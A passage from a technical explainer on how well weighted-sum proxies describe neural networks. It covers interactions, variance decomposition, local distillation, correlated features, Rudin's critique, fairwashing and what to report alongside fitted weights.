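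For the second network, the proxy gives both findings a weight of zero. Half of the patients with the first finding get 0.9 and half get 0.1, and the same is true of the patients without it. The second finding follows the same pattern. Fitting to ranks doesn't help, because swapping "yes" and "no" on both findings reverses the order of any weighted sum but leaves this network's outputs unchanged. Rho must therefore equal its own negative, so it is zero. A weighted sum with a cut-off can still match the network's decision for three of the four combinations by flagging everyone with at least one finding.

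### Effects that change direction

A single feature can cause the same failure. For example, a network that predicts a disease that peaks in middle age might return 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for five equally common age groups. The rise and the fall cancel, so the weight on age is zero, and so are $R^2$ and rho. An analyst who dropped features with small weights would drop age, even though it is the only feature this network uses.

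An off-centre peak can be more misleading, because the fit then looks reasonable. If the outputs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, least squares gives age a weight of 0.14 per group, with an $R^2$ of 0.56. The proxy gives its highest score, 0.74, to the oldest group, for which the network outputs a probability of only 0.5.

### Thresholds and saturation

Many effects level off. A rank-fitted sum can still work if the levelling off applies to the whole sum, but not always if it applies to a single feature. The logits of the two networks below differ for only one of six kinds of patient.

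| $(x_1,x_2)$ | Cap on the whole sum: $\min(2x_1+x_2,\,3)$ | Cap on one feature: $2\min(x_1,1)+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 3 |

A weighted sum with weights of 2 and 1 never reverses the first network's ranking of two patients. Its ranking differs only in separating patients who tie at the network's cap.

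No weights can reproduce the second network's ranking. It ranks (1, 0) above (0, 1), which requires $w_1>w_2$. It also ranks (1, 1) above (2, 0), which requires $w_1+w_2>2w_1$, or $w_2>w_1$. If the six kinds of patient are equally common, least squares gives both features a weight of 1, which ties both pairs. $R^2$ is 0.86 for the first network and 0.80 for the second, so it hardly distinguishes them.

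### Splitting the network's variance

A method called functional ANOVA measures how much each kind of departure contributes. It writes the network's output as

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

where $f_0$ is the average output. The main effect of a feature, $f_i(x_i)=E[f(x)\mid x_i]-f_0$, is how far the average output at one value of the feature lies from $f_0$. The later terms are the interactions, which contain whatever the main effects miss. When the features are independent, all these parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. The least-squares proxy captures only the straight-line part of each main effect, which gives

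$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\underbrace{\sum_i w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i)}_{\text{weighted sum}}+\underbrace{\sum_i\mathrm{Var}\big(f_i(x_i)-w_ix_i\big)}_{\text{curves}}+\underbrace{\text{variance of the interactions}}_{\text{out of reach of both}}$$

The middle term is how much the proxy would gain if we replaced each weight with a curve. The table applies the split to the examples so far, including the made-up network with two hidden units introduced at the start. Percentages are rounded.

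| Network | Weighted sum | Curves would add | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 with both findings | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.9 with exactly one finding | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Peak in middle age | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cap on one feature | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Cap on the whole sum | 86% | 9% | 4% |
| Made-up network | 73% | 2% | 24% |

For the made-up network, drawing a curve for each feature would be wasted effort. Almost everything the weighted sum misses there is interaction.

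The size of the interactions also depends on the scale of the output. The cap on the whole sum creates some interaction, although a weighted sum still orders those patients without reversals. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case, where the output is the sign of a weighted sum. In its figures, an interaction accounts for 11% of the variance, yet the weighted sum inside the function ranks every case correctly, apart from ties. A large interaction share is therefore a reason to check the ranking separately.

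They also measured how much of several trained models' output the main effects explain. The $R^2$ was about 1 for a mushroom classifier, 0.45 for a random forest trained on Connect-4 positions, 0.36 for a deep network trained on results of the video game Dota 2, and 0.003 for a network that classifies poker hands. The poker figure makes sense because a pair or a flush depends on how the cards match and hardly at all on any single card. These main effects give each category of a feature its own value, so the figures are upper limits for a proxy with one weight per feature. For an MLP that recognises the digit 3 in black-and-white images, the limit is exact, because each pixel has only two values and one weight can fully represent its main effect. A weighted sum of the pixels explains 54% of the variance in that network's probability.

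The split is less tidy when features are correlated, as *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024) points out. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) explains that an interaction is then still uncorrelated with the main effects of its own features, but other parts can overlap. A clinic can avoid the problem by fitting a weighted sum, a sum of curves and a flexible model to the network's outputs and comparing their $R^2$ on held-out patients. The gap between the weighted sum and the sum of curves shows what curves would add, and the gap between the sum of curves and the flexible model shows what only interactions can explain.

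### When the mix of patients changes

All these percentages depend on the population. For example, the percentage for the network that returns 0.9 for exactly one finding changes with the share of patients who have both findings, even when the other three combinations remain as common as one another.

| Patients with both findings | Weight on each finding | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
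| 1% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | −0.16 | 0.10 |

The network is the same in every row. When no patients have both findings, only three combinations remain, and a constant and two weights can match any three values. Ferrere and colleagues use the same three combinations to show that main effects can account for an interaction when the data lack one combination.

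For a clinic in the first row, the proxy would fit the network perfectly, even on held-out patients from the same clinic. But for the clinic's first patient with both findings, the proxy would give a score of 1.7 and the network would give a probability of 0.1.

In least squares, the fitted weights can depend on how the inputs are distributed. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends this result to other types of regression and proposes using the dependence to define when a model has the wrong form. The clinic can test for it by refitting the proxy with some groups of patients, such as the old or the very ill, counted more heavily. If the proxy's weights change by more than sampling error, the network isn't linear over those patients.

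Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, show the effect on a trained network with two features. They drew circles of different sizes around one case, sampled points evenly from each circle, and fitted a logistic regression to the network's decisions at those points. The first feature's weight was positive in the widest circle and negative in the narrower ones. The regression also generally matched the network better as the circle shrank.

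### When the loss is small

There is one well-known situation in which a weighted sum loses nothing. Suppose the features of ill and healthy patients are normally distributed with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The logit of the true probability is the log of the ratio of the two densities plus a constant. The squared terms in the densities cancel, leaving

$$z=(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}x+\text{constant}$$

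A network that learns these probabilities well is nearly linear on the logit scale, however many hidden units it has.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained classifiers to distinguish factual from hallucinated text using a language model's internal activations. Logistic regression, which relies on a weighted sum of the activations, did about as well as an MLP with 256 hidden units. Across three language models and three datasets, their AUCs never differed by more than 0.002, and both averaged 0.952. When the direction joining the two classes' average activations was removed, the AUC fell to 0.499, which is chance. Changing the penalty on the weights had a larger effect than switching to the MLP. On instruction-tuned versions of the language models, a stronger penalty raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.935 to 0.957.

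The result holds for examples from the datasets. In a small pilot with answers a language model wrote itself, the direction found on the dataset examples did no better than chance. Lee and colleagues also cite work in which MLPs beat linear classifiers on free-form text.

Results for DNA models are similar. Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *GENEB*, trained logistic regression and an MLP on the outputs of 11 DNA models for 13 tasks. They scored each classifier with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. The MLP scored 0.011 higher on average across the 11 models, and at most 0.052 higher for any one model. Across the 143 combinations of model and task, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.964. This indicates that combinations that are easy for one classifier tend to be easy for the other, but it doesn't measure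 whether the classifiers agree on individual sequences. Within single tasks, the rank correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.98.

Both studies trained the linear classifier and the MLP on labels, rather than training one to imitate the other. The results are evidence that a linear model can be about as accurate as an MLP, but only indirect evidence about fidelity. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of cases may agree on every case or on as few as 80%.

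The inputs also differ from clinical features such as age and blood pressure. A large network has already transformed the text or DNA into thousands of numbers, and that step may include much of the nonlinear computation the classifier needs. Similarly, a small MLP does its nonlinear computation in its hidden layers, and its logit is exactly a weighted sum of the units in the last one. Age and blood pressure have not been transformed in this way, so a network trained on them may need to do more nonlinear computation itself.

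### Adding curves and products

The most direct fix is to add the missing terms to the proxy. For the middle-age network, adding the distance from the middle age group makes the fit exact, and adding the square of that distance instead explains 92% of the variance. Generalised additive models learn such curves from the data. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes these models and later versions that add interactions between pairs of features. Curves make the proxy only slightly harder to read. The reader has to look up a value on a graph instead of multiplying by a weight, but the difference between two patients' scores is still a sum of one term per feature.

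Products cost more. The network that returns 0.9 for exactly one finding is

$$0.1+0.8x_1+0.8x_2-1.6x_1x_2$$

The first finding raises the probability by 0.8 in patients without the second finding and lowers it by 0.8 in patients with it. Someone who reads only the weight of 0.8 on $x_1$ gets the direction of the effect wrong for half the patients who have the first finding. The number of feature products also grows quickly with the number of features, as in Belrose and Rigg's quadratic approximation.

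Adding interactions between features can improve the fit, but it can also make the sum much longer. For the digit network, Ferrere and colleagues needed 674 terms to reach an $R^2$ of 0.54 with main effects alone. Adding interactions between nearby pixels raised it to 0.77 with 2,500 terms, 0.83 with 5,000 and 0.86 with 10,000. A sum of 10,000 terms is too long for a person to read, although a clinical model with a dozen features might need only two or three interaction terms.

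### Splitting the patients into groups

A tree can divide the patients by simple tests and use a separate weighted sum in each group. Herbinger and colleagues tested four algorithms that build such trees. In one experiment, three features were spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the function to imitate was

$$x_1+4x_2+3x_2x_3$$

A single weighted sum explains 85% of the output's variance. Splitting the data at $x_3=0$ and fitting a weighted sum to each group gives $x_2$ a weight of 2.5 in one group and 5.5 in the other. Splitting $x_3$ into $k$ equal ranges leaves $0.15/k^2$ of the variance unexplained, so doubling the number of groups cuts the unexplained share to a quarter. The experimental results match this calculation. When the algorithms imitated a linear model that included the product of $x_2$ and $x_3$, trees with about two groups reached an $R^2$ of 0.963 on test data, and trees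 with about 16 reached 0.999.

Sixteen groups, each with three weights and a constant, take 64 numbers to replace a formula with three coefficients. Trees are a better choice when a feature's effect changes abruptly between groups. In an experiment with four such groups, two of the algorithms consistently found a tree with four leaves, while the other two split on a less useful feature and needed many more leaves. Curved effects also make the trees deeper, because the algorithm has to cut each curve into nearly straight pieces. For smooth interactions, Herbinger and colleagues suggest considering additive models with pairwise terms instead.

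The made-up network has four regions and is exactly linear in each, which suits this method, but the boundaries between the regions run diagonally, along $x_1+x_2=0$ and $x_1-x_2=0$. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate them with a staircase of many small groups.

### Passing the hard cases to the network

A clinic can also limit the weighted sum to cases where it works. *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors* (Rafique, Wang and Lin, 2019) gives each class its own weighted sum. If one class outscores all the others by at least a set margin, the linear rule classifies the case. Otherwise the black-box model does. Training fits the weights and margins together and penalizes wide margins so that the linear rule classifies a larger share of cases.

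In survey data on illness among young children in India, the linear rule classified 77.7% of cases. The combined system was 66.4% accurate, compared with 66.0% for a random forest alone. On the three other datasets, accuracy fell as the linear rule classified a larger share of cases, and using it for every case lowered accuracy a lot.

The linear rule itself makes the decision in the cases it handles, so it describes exactly how those decisions are made. But the clinic still has to run the network, and it gets no readable reason for decisions about patients near the boundary, where doctors may want one most.

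### One linear model for each patient

The last repair is to fit a new weighted sum for every case instead of using a single set of weights, as Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) do in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*. They demonstrate this by predicting the fuel economy of cars from eight features, such as weight, horsepower and model year. Each weighted sum is a LASSO regression trained to approximate TabPFN, a large pretrained network for tabular data.

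The method has three steps.

1. Use cross-validation to compare the squared error of one global LASSO with the teacher's. For the cars, the errors were 12.81 and 6.31, a ratio of 2.03. If the ratio is 1 or less, the teacher offers no improvement, and the method uses the global model for every case.
2. For the car to be predicted, weight each training car by how close the teacher's prediction for it is to the teacher's prediction for the new car. Writing $\hat\phi$ for the teacher and $\hat\sigma^2_\phi$ for the variance of its predictions, the weight $S_j$ is proportional to

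$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat\phi(x_j)-\hat\phi(x^*))^2}{\hat\sigma_\phi^2}\right)$$

3. Fit a LASSO to the true outcomes of the training cars with these weights. Add one artificial case, which has the new car's features and the teacher's prediction as its outcome.

The teacher's predictions for the training cars come from cross-fitting. The artificial case has a weight of $\hat\mu/\sqrt{n_\text{eff}}$, where $\hat\mu$ is the ratio from step 1 and $n_\text{eff}=1/\sum_j S_j^2$ is roughly the number of training cars that contribute meaningfully. At the median $n_\text{eff}$ of 141 out of 235, the teacher's prediction has about 17% as much weight as all the training cars together. It has more weight when few training cars are similar.

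On test cars, the mean squared error was 10.81 for the global LASSO, 5.25 for the teacher and 5.59 for the local models. These correspond to typical errors of about 3.3, 2.3 and 2.4 miles per gallon. The local models recovered 94% of the teacher's improvement over the global LASSO. They also captured differences that the global model had averaged away. For example, the number of cylinders helped to predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars, but the global LASSO gave it a weight of zero.

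Craig and colleagues repeated the comparison on 17 regression datasets with 159 to 4,177 cases and 5 to 51 features. With the same kind of teacher and student, the local models beat the global LASSO on all 17, by a median of 0.11 in $R^2$. They recovered between 72% and 104% of the teacher's improvement, and the median was again 94%. The median gap to the teacher was 0.006, and on 14 datasets the gap was below 0.02. None of the teachers was a small MLP, and all the outcomes were numerical. The method extends to logistic regression, but these results don't show how well it works for classification.

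The drawback is that each of the 157 test cars has its own set of weights, so an exchange rate between two features holds for only one car. To make sense of the models, Craig and colleagues refitted each one 100 times with a little random noise, grouped cars with similar weights and found three stable groups. The refits also show which features are reliable. For one mid-range car, vehicle weight was selected in every refit, but the number of cylinders in only 75% and horsepower in 70%.

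Accurate local predictions don't guarantee informative weights. For example, suppose a network returns 0.9 for patients with exactly one of two findings. The patients with similar predictions are those with only the first finding and those with only the second. Because the network returns 0.9 for both groups, a local model fitted to them predicts close to 0.9 with weights of almost zero on both findings. Its predictions are accurate, but its weights don't show that the network's output depends on having one finding without the other.

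Local distillation also needs the teacher's prediction for every new case, so it can't replace the network on a system too simple to run one. Because the students learn mainly from true outcomes, their weights describe the network less directly than those of a proxy fitted only to its outputs.

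## What the weights do and do not show

A weight gives the change in the proxy's score when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. This change, the feature's effect on the network's output, and its effect on the patient's health can all differ, even when the proxy reproduces the network perfectly.

Suppose some of a clinic's patients have severe high blood pressure, which their records don't mention. All of them take tablets for it, and nobody else does. Their risk of heart disease is 35%, and it would be 50% without the tablets. Everyone else's risk is 10%. A network that sees only whether a patient takes the tablets learns to return 0.35 or 0.10, so the weighted sum gives the tablets a weight of 0.25. That weight describes the network exactly, but a doctor who took it as a reason to stop the tablets would raise these patients' risk by 15 percentage points. More data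 wouldn't help, because the network would still learn only how often patients get ill under their current treatment.

A weight can also be wrong about the network. Suppose the clinic's patients come from two hospitals. Half of North's patients have had no earlier admissions and half have had two, while all of South's have had exactly one. The network ignores the hospital and returns 0.2 for patients with no admissions and 0.8 for everyone else. Least squares gives

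$$s = 0.2 + 0.3\times\text{admissions} + 0.3\times\text{South}$$

The weighted sum matches the network for every patient, and it would also match on held-out patients from the same hospitals. Yet South has a weight of 0.3 even though the network doesn't use the hospital. The weight corrects the straight line's error on patients with one admission, all of whom happen to come from South.

Fidelity can't reveal this mistake, but the clinic can detect it by changing the hospital in each patient's record, running the network again and averaging the change in its output, which here is zero. If the average change differs clearly from the feature's weight, that weight partly reflects other features or a curve in the network's response. However, some altered records describe impossible patients, such as one whose body weight has gone up while height and body mass index stayed the same, and the network's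 output for such a record may mean little.

### Correlated features

Two features that rise and fall together can share their weight in many ways without much effect on the ranking. Take systolic and diastolic blood pressure, the two numbers in a reading. Suppose that, once standardised, they are normally distributed with a correlation of $r=0.95$, which is higher than in most groups of real patients. Compare two sets of weights:

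$$s_A = x_1+x_2,\qquad s_B = 2.5x_1-0.5x_2 = (x_1+x_2)+1.5(x_1-x_2)$$

The sum $x_1+x_2$ has a variance of $2(1+r)=3.9$, the difference $x_1-x_2$ has a variance of only $2(1-r)=0.1$, and the two are uncorrelated. The correlation between the scores is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{3.9}{3.9+1.5^2\times0.1}}=0.972$$

and Spearman's rho is 0.970. The second score reverses the sign of diastolic pressure and still ranks patients almost as the first one does. The table gives rho between the equal-weight score and two others at different correlations.

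| Weights | $r=0$ | $r=0.8$ | $r=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.690 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| 2.5 and −0.5 | 0.537 | 0.886 | 0.970 |

The two scores differ greatly only for unusual patients. For a patient with readings $(0.5,\,1.5)$, the first score is 2 and the second is 0.5, but only about one patient in 600 has readings that far apart.

When the network is nonlinear, the fitted weights have sampling error, and correlation between features makes each weight less precise. If two blood pressure readings have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each reading's weight is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, while the standard error of the sum of the two weights is 28% lower. The data therefore give a much more precise estimate of the readings' combined effect than of how much each reading contributes to it.

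Correlation between features causes a different problem when the proxy is limited to a few features. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome equal to $x_1+x_2$ plus noise. Three other features had no effect on the outcome, but each had a correlation of 0.8 with both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ was only 0.5. A random forest's standard importance scores were higher for all three irrelevant features than for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

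The same correlations would mislead someone looking for the single feature that best approximates the network. For a network that computes exactly $x_1+x_2$, each real feature alone explains 75% of the variance in the output, but each irrelevant feature explains 85% because it tracks both real ones. A least-squares fit to all five features would give the irrelevant ones a weight of zero.

### Checking the weights

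Refitting the proxy on resampled patients, with the network unchanged, shows how precisely the data determine the weights for that network. Retraining the network on resampled labels and fitting a new proxy each time shows whether another network trained in the same way would have led to similar weights. Suppose the weight on diastolic pressure is −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across resampled patients and 0.30 across retrained networks. The negative sign is then reliable for this network, but it may be an accident of training. The first standard deviation is enough for someone auditing the network, but someone who wants to learn about heart disease also needs the second, and would still face the problem of the tablets.

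Grouping related features makes the weights more stable. Hemenway and Wolfe averaged the essay features within groups before fitting, and the resulting proxies approximated the networks poorly. Fitting all the features and grouping them afterwards is safer because the grouping doesn't change the scores. For the two blood pressure readings, the combined term $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ has a standard deviation of 1.97 with weights of 1 and 1, and 2.03 with weights of 2.5 and −0.5. A clinic that reports the importance of "blood pressure" would reach nearly the same conclusion from either fit.

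Some analysts force weights to have the sign that experts expect. Suppose the network's logit is $2.5x_1-0.5x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ represent systolic and diastolic pressure. If the analyst allows no negative weights, least squares gives weights of 2.025 and 0, and the proxy still explains 99.4% of the logit's variance. This proxy is easier to defend to doctors, but it no longer shows that the network lowers its estimate when diastolic pressure rises and systolic pressure stays the same. The network may be right to do this, since a wide gap between the two readings can be a sign of stiff arteries.

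Sign constraints can also hide a dangerous pattern. A doctor who knows that the tablets lower the risk might forbid a positive weight on them. The weight would then become zero, and nobody reading the rule would learn that the network predicts a higher risk for patients who take the tablets. Sign constraints make sense for a rule that the clinic will use, but a description of the network should show the unconstrained weights beside the constrained ones.

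### Lists of important features

Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues (2025) compared feature importance in linear and neural models in *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data*. They predicted environmental, social and governance scores for 1,062 small and medium-sized firms from each firm's industry and five financial figures. For each score, they trained a linear regression and a network with five hidden units. They measured importance by Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution to a prediction over different orders of adding the features. The rank correlation between the two models' importances was 0.6 for the environmental score, −0.143 for the social score and −0.714 for the governance score.

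In the governance models, industry had the largest share of total importance in the linear regression (44.6%) and the smallest in the network (10.5%). Both models were trained on the true scores, so neither was a proxy for the other. But a least-squares proxy often has nearly the same weights as a linear model fitted to the labels, so a proxy for the governance network might also have ranked industry first, even though industry contributed least to that network's predictions.

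The correlations are weak evidence, however. With only six features, two unrelated rankings have a correlation of at least 0.714, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The governance network's importances were also close together, between 10.5% and 19.6%, so small changes could reorder them. Feature contributions also varied a lot between the five networks that Auricchio and colleagues trained, each on a different overlapping part of the data. For governance, the standard deviation of every feature's average contribution across the five networks was larger than its mean.

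Two networks can also share most of their important features and still measure different things. Hemenway and Wolfe compared networks that scored essays for expression with networks that scored them for conventions, such as grammar and punctuation. They measured how important each feature was in random forests that imitated the networks. Of the 20 most important features for each quality, 15 to 18 were the same, depending on the assignment. Two random choices of 20 from the 61 features would share between six and seven on average. A measure of how well an essay holds together came first in all six forests. But vocabulary counted for more in expression, while clause length and readability counted for more in conventions. A list of the top features without their importances would have hidden most of these differences.

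### Comparing weights with stated reasons

Researchers can ask a language model for its reasons and compare them with fitted weights. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* did this with choices between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model had to choose an option and name the attribute that mattered most.

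There were 400 pairs for fitting and 100 for testing, on each of three themes: drugs, policies and software. Every pair appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and of the options, and the model answered each version three times. The experiment covered four language models, each with more and less reasoning. For each combination of model, setting and theme, a logistic regression estimated

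$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{A}) = \beta_0+\sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

where $d_f$ is option A's advantage on attribute $f$, from −2 to 2. The term $\beta_f d_f$ is that attribute's contribution, and the main driver of a choice is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the regression predicts.

The regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices on the test pairs, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all four attributes equally. The attribute the language model named matched the main driver only 61.0% of the time, and this figure ranged from 37% to 85% across models and themes.

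The mismatch could come from the stated reasons or from the regression. A more flexible model, which could give each combination of advantages its own probability, predicted 80.6% of choices, so the additive form lost almost no accuracy. Much of the remaining error probably came from inconsistency in the language models, whose choices on two versions of the same problem agreed only 73% of the time.

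Some mismatches also occurred when the two largest contributions were nearly equal. In the quarter of cases where they were closest, the named attribute differed from the main driver 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

The best evidence comes from changing the options. The experimenters took 314 cases, from three of the model and theme combinations, where the stated reason and the main driver differed, and removed one attribute or the other from the prompt. Removing the main driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the stated reason changed it in 36%. Some choices would have changed anyway because the models were inconsistent, but that applies to both figures. The weights were therefore a better guide to the language models' behaviour than the reasons the models gave. A clinic can test its own weights similarly, by setting one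 feature at a time to its average and checking whether the features with the largest contributions change the network's output most.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining a network with a simpler model is a mistake when the decisions are serious. The simpler model is wrong wherever it differs from the network, and if it never differs, nobody needs the network. If the two agree 90% of the time, a person affected by a decision can't tell whether their case is among the 10% where the explanation is wrong. The organisation also has two models to check for errors instead of one.

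Rudin objects to treating a simpler model as an explanation even when its outputs match the original's perfectly, because it may reach them from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Race could get a weight in the linear model just as South did in the clinic's proxy. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

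Rudin proposes training a readable model from the start instead. Rudin finds that complex models often have no significant advantage in accuracy when the data is structured and the features are meaningful. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs.

One reply to Rudin's argument is that the clinic can use the proxy itself to make decisions. The weights then describe the decisions exactly, whether or not they describe the network. This reply mostly concedes the argument, since the clinic ends up with a readable model and used the network only to fit it. It doesn't justify keeping the network in use and giving patients the proxy's weights as the reason for the network's decisions.

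A clinic that keeps the network can run both models on each patient and withhold the explanation when their outputs differ. This identifies the 10% of cases where the proxy gets the network's output wrong. It doesn't detect when the two models rely on different features but give the same output, as they did for every patient in the hospital example.

The proxy can also be used to audit the network, since an audit only has to find something worth investigating. Hemenway and Wolfe compared the 15 most important features for each quality of writing with the official scoring guide. For expression, features that matched the guide had 90% to 95% of the importance. For conventions, they had only 12% to 18%, and general signs of a complete, connected essay had most of the importance. The networks may have based their conventions scores on the overall quality of the essay instead of its grammar. But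 the result could also be explained by the crudeness of the grammar features, or by the judgment of the single researcher who decided which features matched the guide. The finding is a good reason to test the conventions networks on essays that differ only in their grammar. Rudin's objection applies to anyone who stops at the summary, as ProPublica did.

Finally, the proxy's errors can help locate the nonlinearity. For the earlier network that returned 0.9 only for patients with both of two findings, the best weighted sum was too low for patients with neither finding or both, and too high for patients with exactly one. That pattern points to an interaction between the two findings. Errors that change sign along a single feature suggest a curve. This use depends on the proxy being wrong, so Rudin's argument doesn't count against it. It requires plotting the errors against the features, since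 a single figure such as $R^2$ isn't enough. It also misses any nonlinearity that correlated features hide, as South did.

### Making an unfair model look fair

An audit is much less reliable when the organisation under audit chooses the proxy. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Fairwashing*. They trained a random forest on American census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The share it predicted to be high earners differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. They found a short list of rules that agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. A company could show such rules to an auditor as an honest summary of its model.

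Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found the same problem with logistic regression. They tried several kinds of complex model, including neural networks, and four measures of unfairness. In every combination, they found a logistic regression less than half as unfair as the model it was meant to explain. Its agreement with that model was still high:

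| Data | Agreement above |
|---|---|
| Census incomes | 92% |
| Bank marketing | 96% |
| New arrests (COMPAS data) | 81% |
| Credit card defaults | 90% |

These proxies matched the complex models almost as closely as proxies fitted without regard to fairness. They matched them about as closely for people whose data had not been used in the fitting, so testing on held-out cases wouldn't expose most of these proxies.

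A proxy can agree with the network about most people and still greatly understate the gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a network approves 300 of 1,000 men and 130 of 1,000 women, a gap of 17 percentage points. A proxy that rejects 45 more men and approves 45 more women has a gap of 8 points. It disagrees with the network about 90 of 2,000 people, so its fidelity is 95.5%.

The simplest protection is to measure unfairness directly on the network's decisions, without a proxy. Aïvodji and colleagues also suggest computing the range of unfairness among all proxies that reach a given fidelity. If that range runs from very fair to very unfair, one proxy's fairness is weak evidence of the network's fairness. The range was wider for the census income data than for the COMPAS data, so it would be easier to mislead an auditor about the income model.

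### What to report with the weights

Weights are hard to interpret without the details of how the analyst obtained them. A made-up report for the clinic might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Network and target | The network in use since March 2026; its logits, capped at the values for 0.1% and 99.9% |
| Features and scaling | 13 features, with the unit, mean and standard deviation of each; weights per standard deviation |
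| Data | 2,000 of the clinic's patients from 2025, none of whom the network was trained on |
| Agreement on 700 held-out patients | $R^2$ of 0.88 on logits; rho of 0.93 overall, 0.90 for women and 0.95 for men; 8 of the top 10 patients in common |
| Intervals | Sum of the two blood pressure weights: 0.61, with a range of 0.55 to 0.67 across resampled patients and 0.48 to 0.74 across retrained networks |
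| Known failures | Scores too low for patients over 80 with diabetes; no patients under 30 in the data |

The report should also list any features the analyst left out and any weights whose signs the analyst fixed in advance. If the analyst compared several proxies, readers need to know how many and why the analyst chose this one, because proxies with similar fidelity can give very different impressions of the same network.
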